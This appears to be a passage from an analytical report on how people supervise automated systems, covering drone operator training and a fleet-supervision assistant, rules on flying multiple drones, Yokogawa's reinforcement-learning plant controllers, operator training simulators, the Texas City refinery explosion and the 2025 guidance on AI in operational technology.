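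| Aircraft broadcasting its position | Judge whether the drone's automatic avoidance is enough |
| Traffic near the edge of the permitted area | Decide what to do when avoiding the traffic could take the drone over the boundary |
| Motor failure | Recognise it, then bring the drone back or cut the remaining motors |
| Battery draining fast | Find the problem and recover the drone in time |
| Both links lost, then traffic | Follow the drone on the airspace display and keep the crew informed |

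These exercises are well chosen. In several, the automation keeps working but lacks information or has conflicting goals, the kind of failure that Halden's researchers say is neglected in experiments. The random order also made trainees diagnose each problem, although they knew the session would include emergencies.

Finally, the trainees flew real drones from Langley's operations centre. They practised giving manual commands, avoiding traffic and handling an encounter with another drone, but did not practise responding to equipment failures. Each trainee flew one drone with support from four other people, including a radar operator and a safety officer, so the centre was still far from having one person supervise several drones.

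Instructors judged each trainee's decisions, confidence, communication, response to emergencies and use of procedures, and passed only those who were competent in every area. A trainee who mishandled a scenario discussed it with the instructor and tried again. Nobody had to repeat a scenario more than once, and all five trainees qualified.

### What the instructors learned

The most useful technique was to have trainees explain each step and the reason for it. This exposed people who knew a procedure but did not understand it. Some of the most overconfident trainees had flown recently and often. They rushed and skipped steps, and their explanations revealed superficial or mistaken ideas about the systems. A user profile that relied on recent flying hours would therefore have overrated their readiness. Trainees with little experience of the equipment responded late and said little to the crew,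 but improved as they came to understand the equipment.

Instructors found that trainees absorbed less after about four hours. When two or three weeks passed between sessions, trainees often forgot some earlier material and had to review it. The qualification has a 90-day currency requirement. If routine flights are enough to meet it, an operator could stay current without practising any of the nine emergencies, since those took place only in the simulator. A short simulator session every few weeks would be a sensible addition, but a specialist engineer had to be on site to run the simulator. Revesz and colleagues want controls that instructors can use themselves.

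Revesz and colleagues did not measure transfer of training. Each trainee completed three or four live flights, which shows that they could do the job in normal conditions. But the study had no comparison group, and the trainees were experienced operators who might have managed those flights without the course. The researchers also recorded eye movements, mouse clicks and ratings of workload and trust, but do not report the results. They acknowledge that they relied on instructors' judgement, and they propose tests before and after training, a control group, and checks on retention and transfer.

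A course for fleets would need exercises that this one lacked. An instructor could simulate a failure in a second drone while the trainee is still dealing with the first, and mark both how the trainee divides attention and how each problem ends. Trainees should also practise handing a drone to a colleague, who needs time to understand its situation before taking over. Langley has since expanded its simulator to seven vehicles, according to *Uncrewed Aerial System Traffic Management Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, so it has the equipment for such exercises.

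### An assistant for watching four drones

In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested ten licensed drone pilots at Ames. Each pilot supervised four simulated drones mapping a fire and the firebreaks that bulldozers were cutting. The pilots gave orders through "plays", ready-made sets of actions such as returning to base, landing immediately or reassigning one drone's remaining route to another.

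The assistant showed a mission risk score from 0 to 100 and sent chat messages when the score changed. When the score was 50 or higher, the assistant recommended a play and selected it in the menu for the pilot to approve, change or ignore. Pilots could type "why" to get the reason. The researchers had scripted all of this in advance. Without the assistant, pilots had the same map, timeline and plays but had to notice problems themselves.

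Each pilot flew four trials of about 15 minutes, two with the assistant and two without. In one trial of each pair, a single drone's battery drained unusually fast. In the other, worsening visibility affected all four drones.

| Measure | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on the battery problem | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Acted on the weather | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average time to first play, battery | 77.5 seconds (2 pilots) | 43.0 seconds (5 pilots) |
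| Average time to first play, weather | 66.8 seconds (5 pilots) | 33.5 seconds (10 pilots) |
| Workload (lower means less) | 22.4 | 20.9 |
| Self-rated situation awareness (maximum 46) | 27.4 | 27.3 |
| Trust in automation (maximum 5) | 4.3 | 4.6 |

The differences in workload, awareness and trust were not significant, but with only ten pilots, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The response times are also hard to compare, because the averages without the assistant leave out everyone who never responded.

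Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant difference in performance, but the difference in how many pilots acted is hard to attribute to chance. Eight pilots acted on the battery problem only when they had the assistant, and none acted only without it. If the assistant made no difference, the probability of such a one-sided result would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%. Five pilots acted on the weather problem only with the assistant, for which the probability is about 6%. Half the pilots, five in all, used the assistant first, so they had already dealt with a failing battery that day when they had to find one alone. At least three of them must still have missed it.

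The pilots' ratings of their own awareness barely changed, even though eight pilots had missed a failing battery. People can't lower their rating for something they never noticed, so self-ratings are a poor test of whether a supervisor is keeping track of a fleet. Pausing the exercise to ask about each drone's battery would probably have revealed the gap in awareness.

The study shows that people watching four drones on a quiet mission can miss a serious fault, and that a prompt makes them act. It does not show that they needed an AI teammate, since a simple battery alarm might have worked as well. The assistant was never wrong, and all but one of the pilots followed its recommendation in both trials. The other pilot acted before the recommendation arrived. A follow-up should compare the assistant with ordinary alarms, then test how pilots respond when it misses one fault and recommends the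 wrong play for another. It should also include overlapping problems, because even the weather event, which was supposed to be harder, needed only one command to bring all four drones home.

NASA has also worked with Wisk, a developer of autonomous air taxis, on a simulation in which one person supervised three aircraft and talked to air traffic controllers. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* lists the measures, including response times, delays and workload, but gives no results.

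### Rules for supervising several drones

Under current US rules for small drones, one person may not fly more than one at a time without a waiver. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed new rules, known as Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The agency would judge proposals to fly multiple drones case by case, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. The simpler of two kinds of authorisation would limit a company's fleet size, which is different from limiting how many drones each person supervises.

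For larger or riskier operations, a "flight coordinator" would watch the drones and intervene if necessary. The coordinator would not need an FAA pilot's certificate, so much would depend on the quality of the training programme that the company would have to develop instead. An executive order had set a deadline of 2 April 2026 for the final rule, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final rule has been under White House review since 10 July and that the legal deadline is 7 December.

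In the EU, drone flights that carry more than a low risk generally need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. EASA's *Regular update of the AMC and GM to Commission Implementing Regulation* describes SORA 2.5, a new version of the standard assessment method, which the agency adopted in September 2025. The accompanying guidance, *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (EASA, 2025), adds "multiple simultaneous operations" to its list of terms.

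Regulators can reasonably judge each case separately while the evidence is so thin, because a number of drones per person that is safe for crop surveys may be unsafe for deliveries over a city. But they should ask for more than a calculation of average workload. A company that wants one person to supervise ten drones could show, in a simulator, how its ordinary staff handle two unrelated failures at once after an uneventful hour.

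## Chemical plants: AI controllers and operator training simulators

The operator of a chemical plant often supervises hundreds of automatic control loops, each holding one temperature, pressure or liquid level near its target. In 2022 the Japanese company Yokogawa used software to set the valves of a working plant, after the software had learned by trial and error in a simulation. Yokogawa made the technique a standard part of its main control system in November 2026. Operators have to take over if the software fails, and plants have long used training simulators to prepare them for other failures.

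### Ordinary control and the learned controller

Each loop has a sensor, a controller and usually a valve. Most controllers use a formula called PID:

valve setting = *P* × error + *I* × accumulated error + *D* × rate of change of error

The error is the gap between the target and the reading. Engineers tune the constants *P*, *I* and *D*. The *P* term responds to the present error, the *I* term grows for as long as an error persists, and the *D* term responds to how fast the error is changing. In the reactor with fouled pipes, the *I* term kept opening the cooling valve further all night.

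A distributed control system, or DCS, runs the loops and displays them to the operator. Many plants add advanced process control, which predicts the plant's response with a mathematical model and adjusts the loops' targets. A separate safety system shuts equipment down when a reading crosses a dangerous limit. The operator handles alarms and anything the loops cannot manage. Yokogawa (2022) describes how a sudden change in air temperature, for example from rain, forces experienced operators to halt automatic control and change the settings themselves.

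A learned controller takes over some of this remaining manual work. It sets valves directly, as a PID loop does, but it can respond to many readings and balance conflicting goals.

### Two valves in Yokkaichi

Yokogawa's first plant was a JSR plant in Yokkaichi, now part of ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had to keep the column's liquid level steady and its product pure while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible, and the weather kept disrupting this. Neither the DCS nor advanced process control could manage the two valves involved, so operators set them by hand.

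The software, FKDPP, is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data, and the software tried out valve settings there and received a score for each result. Such algorithms generally aim for the best total over time:

total = *r*₁ + *g* × *r*₂ + *g*² × *r*₃ + …

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the scores at successive steps, and *g*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. In an invented example, using extra steam costs one point in each of three steps. Waiting for waste heat to build up lets the level stray, which costs two points in the first step and nothing afterwards. If *g* is 0.9, the totals are −2.71 for steam and −2 for waiting, so the software learns to wait. If *g* is 0.3, they are −1.39 and −2, and it learns to use the steam. A far-sighted controller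 may therefore make a move that looks wrong to someone watching the level.

Before connecting the software, the companies checked it against past operating data, including how it would have responded to earlier problems. They then ran it on live data and checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators at this stage typed the software's valve settings into the DCS themselves. This was better preparation than shadow mode because the plant responded to the software's settings while operators could still reject each one.

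The software then controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa reports that operators basically only had to monitor it and that the product met its specifications. The run provides little evidence about rare failures, since a controller that failed once a year on average would have a 91% chance of running for 35 days without failing.

### Stopping the AI

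Yokogawa relied on the plant's existing interlocks and other safety functions to keep the software within safe bounds, and the companies planned how to respond to a malfunction. Yokogawa's accounts describe no separate limit on how far or how fast the software could move a valve. The current version is meant to hold the level within 5% of its target, but this performance goal would not limit a faulty output.

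Staff at the plant told Yokogawa that if things went wrong, they could stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation. But the DCS had never been able to run these two valves automatically, so someone would have to set them by hand. The fallback therefore depends on a skill that operators no longer need in their daily work. One of the staff said a human cannot operate both valves at the same time, and ENEOS Materials says the industry's experienced workers are retiring. In a few years, the people on shift may never have controlled the column manually, the concern Bainbridge reported about automated plants in 1983.

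During the 35 days, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was adjusting the valves in ways they had not thought of. The calls suggest that they were unsure either what the software was doing or whether they were allowed to stop it. Staff say that operators are now comfortable with the AI and can learn new techniques by watching it. As with MAHALO's familiar advice, only a test with deliberate errors would show whether they still check it closely.

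### What the companies claim

After almost a year of further operation, ENEOS Materials formally adopted the software in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) claims that the software kept control stable while outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and that it used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control did. The 40% does not apply to the whole plant's steam use. Yokogawa does not say which periods it compared or whether the weather and production were similar. Alternating weeks of manual and automatic control would have given a fairer comparison and kept the operators in practice.

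The company's accounts also differ about the control model used after a maintenance shutdown. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after changes made to the plant during the shutdown, and presents this as evidence of robustness. The later account says a new version, modified using plant data, began operating after the shutdown. Both may be true if the old model worked and the new one worked better, but in that case the year of operation tested the revised model, not the one from the 35-day run.

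Yokogawa says that the software reduced operators' workload and mental stress, but gives no workload scores or other measurements. The steam saving may be real, but Yokogawa gives no evidence about how well operators could take over from the software. It does not report how quickly they noticed a problem, how well they understood the column's state, or how well they could still control it after a year of watching.

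### From one column to a standard function

Yokogawa's next major project was much larger. The company announced that several coordinated AI agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). In this process, a liquid containing amines absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Steam then heats the liquid to drive off both gases so that the plant can reuse it. Too little steam or amine can leave toxic hydrogen sulphide in the treated gas.

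Engineers again trained the agents in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that they tested the agents' responses to many disturbances in the simulator and kept the plant's interlocks intact. Yokogawa initially reported that the plant used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, with far fewer manual interventions, though a detailed evaluation was still under way. The company counts fewer interventions as a benefit, but each intervention also gave operators a few minutes of practice.

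Yokogawa (2026) announced on 17 November that a new version of its CENTUM control system would include AI functions as standard, which makes the technique much easier to buy. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news report, the learned controller runs in the same hardware as ordinary loops, and operators monitor it from their usual station, as they would a PID loop. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, but not all existing plants will upgrade or use the function.

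A familiar display saves operators from learning a new screen, but it could mislead them. Operators can usually use the gap between target and reading to predict which way a PID loop will move its valve. A learned controller may also respond to several other readings, so the same display explains less of its behaviour. The new version also includes software that estimates product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows, and shows how much each reading contributed to the estimate. A similar breakdown for the controller would help operators judge an unexpected valve movement.

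Other companies want to automate whole procedures. In POWER, Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy describes the three offshore platforms of Norway's Yggdrasil project, which are due to start production in 2027 and will be controlled from land. The eventual aim is to start them up with one button. This is a supplier's account of a plan, but startup is one of the riskiest parts of plant operation, and operators already get few chances to practise it.

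### Rehearsing a start-up

An operator training simulator has a mathematical model of the process, a copy of the plant's control logic, the operator's usual screens and a station for the instructor. When a trainee closes a valve on the screen, the copied control logic sends the command to the model, which calculates the new flows and temperatures and returns them as sensor readings. Early simulators needed a great deal of programming just to make the screens look right, according to Yokogawa's *Simulation Improves Operator Training*. People in the industry now call these simulators digital twins, according to Chemical Processing's *Operator Training*, although many do not receive live data from the plant.

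Shepherd (1992) argued that designers should simulate the task rather than the equipment, so a simulator need not closely resemble the control panel. Nuclear licensing is stricter and uses a full copy of the control room.

Suppose an instructor loads a saved state in which a distillation tower is cold and nearly empty. The trainee starts the feed at 100 cubic metres an hour. The instructor then freezes the level reading at 2.5 metres and leaves the outlet valve closed. The trainee can detect the fault from the material balance:

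rise in level = (flow in − flow out) × time / cross-section of the tower

With a cross-section of 10 square metres and no outflow, the level rises 10 metres an hour. After half an hour it should be 5 metres higher, so an unchanged reading must be wrong. The trainee should stop the feed, open the outlet and ask a colleague outside to check the level another way.

The simulator can record when the trainee took each step, how long the tower stayed outside its limits and how many alarms sounded. But a trainee who opened the outlet only because it was next on the checklist would get the same automatic score as one who had worked out that the sensor was faulty. The instructor therefore has to ask trainees to explain their reasoning, as NASA's drone instructors did, and should repeat the exercise with a different fault.

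### Texas City

Operators at BP's refinery in Texas City faced almost exactly this problem on 23 March 2005. While restarting a unit with a tall distillation tower, they did not realise for three hours that liquid was flowing into the tower but not out. The tower overfilled, and flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), found that the level transmitter gave false readings, the high-level switch did not trigger its alarm, and the sight glass was too dirty to read.

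The operators relieved repeated pressure spikes in the tower without finding the cause. Their training had consisted of basic instruction, a two-day general course on troubleshooting, computer tutorials and learning on the job. It had not covered the danger of overfilling a tower or how to calculate a material balance. Operators were expected to spend only five hours a year reviewing start-up and shutdown procedures.

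The refinery's training department had pressed for simulators since 2000, and in 2003 investigators of an incident in another unit recommended that managers consider simulator training for all control-board operators. BP already used simulators at its Cherry Point refinery and at the chemical plant next door. But between 1998 and 2004, the training department's budget fell from $2.8 million to $1.4 million and its staff from 28 to 8. After the explosion, the head of the department wrote that the accident would cost enough to buy several simulators for every unit in the refinery.

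Training records were unreliable too. A 2004 audit found that only a quarter of the unit's operators had received annual appraisals, although the person responsible had recorded appraisals for all of them. Managers had also recorded that the unit had a programme of "gun drills", or group discussions of possible emergencies, but auditors found no sign of one.

The CSB concluded that inadequate training contributed to the accident, but other causes make it impossible to say how much a simulator would have helped. The control board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was responsible for three units. BP had set no upper limit for the tower's level, so an instructor relying on its documents might never have simulated an overfilled tower. But the instructor could have based the scenario on a 1994 incident, when another tower in the same unit overfilled, also with a faulty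 level reading.

The Texas City tower had no automatic cut-off for its feed. One with its own working sensor would have been a more reliable safeguard than better practice. This matters for AI controllers that rely on existing interlocks, because a learned controller reading the tower's faulty transmitter might also have kept filling it, and no interlock would have stopped it. By 2025, BP and the other organisations concerned had satisfied the CSB on 25 of its 26 recommendations, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025).

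### Does simulator practice improve diagnosis?

Training simulators are popular, but in *Designing training for process control simulators*, Kluge, Sauer and colleagues (2009) found little rigorous research on whether simulator training methods worked.

The most useful experiments compare one way of training with another. On a simulated process, people who had drilled a set of faults were best at diagnosing those faults. People were better prepared for new faults when they had concentrated on different parts of the task in turn and been taught to keep track of the overall situation. This fits Landman's results with pilots, but these experiments also tested people only in simulators, so they do not show that the training transfers to a real plant.

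Researchers have also studied how to help people retain skills. *Counteracting skill decay* (2014) compared refresher exercises for a simulated plant start-up. *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) compared practice, testing and symbolic rehearsal (going through the steps without performing them) among 240 participants. A later review by Marina Klostermann and colleagues found that even simple refreshers, such as watching a video, can help, according to Ruhr University Bochum. Less experienced employees gained more from practical exercises. The finding on simple refreshers is encouraging for plants that cannot offer long courses, but a unit may run for years between start-ups, far longer than a typical experiment lasts.

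### Practising with the AI

At both Yokkaichi and Fadhili, engineers built a simulator of the process and used it to train the AI. Yokogawa does not mention operators using either simulator to practise taking over. The most expensive part of a training simulator, the process model, therefore already existed. Connecting the operators' screens and the learned controller to it would allow at least three exercises that an ordinary simulator cannot offer:

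| Exercise | What the operator has to do | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The AI stops during sudden rain | Control both valves by hand | Time to steady the level; product quality |
| A level sensor slowly drifts | Notice that the AI is holding the wrong level | Time to detect the fault; readings checked |
| The AI makes an odd but correct move, then a harmful one | Leave the first alone and stop the second | Unnecessary stops and missed errors |

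The last exercise would show whether operators' comfort with the software is justified. If they stop both moves, they do not understand the controller, and if they stop neither, they are no longer supervising it. As with Mallard and its digital twin, tests run on the AI's own model would miss that model's errors. Instructors should therefore alter the simulated plant in some exercises, for example by making the column respond more slowly than the AI expects.

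### The 2025 guidance

Governments have started to address these problems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), other American agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

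CISA and its partners recommend testing AI first on equipment built for tests, then on more realistic systems that are still separate from production. They advise companies to limit AI's active control without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They say that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. They also advise companies to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to a person, and to plan how to bypass a failed AI system.

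The guidance warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the ability to run equipment manually. It suggests teaching them to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. At Texas City, where every level instrument had failed, comparing the flows would have been such a check.

The agencies also tell companies to compare false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose an AI monitor checks a plant once an hour for 10,000 hours, and a fault is present in 10 of them. If the monitor detects 9 of the 10 faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other hours, it produces about 100 false alarms, so only 9 of its roughly 109 alarms are real. Although the monitor is right 99% of the time, operators would soon learn to expect its alarms to be false.

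Yokkaichi's project began before the guidance existed but already followed much of it:

| Recommendation | What Yokogawa reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test before deployment | Simulator, past data, then live data with operators entering the settings | Detailed results of the checks |
| Keep people involved | Operators monitor the AI and can stop it | Evidence that they would notice a bad decision |
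| Provide a fallback | Return to normal DCS operation | A test of manual control after months of AI control |
| Maintain skill | Operators can learn by watching the AI | Regular manual practice |

The guidance does not say how often operators should practise or how well they must perform, so a company could comply with it by writing a procedure and running a short course. A plant that names manual control as its fallback should set a performance standard for operators, such as bringing the column back within its limits in a set time, and test every shift crew against it in the simulator at least once a year. If a crew cannot meet the standard, the plant needs a different fallback, such as an automatic shutdown of the column.
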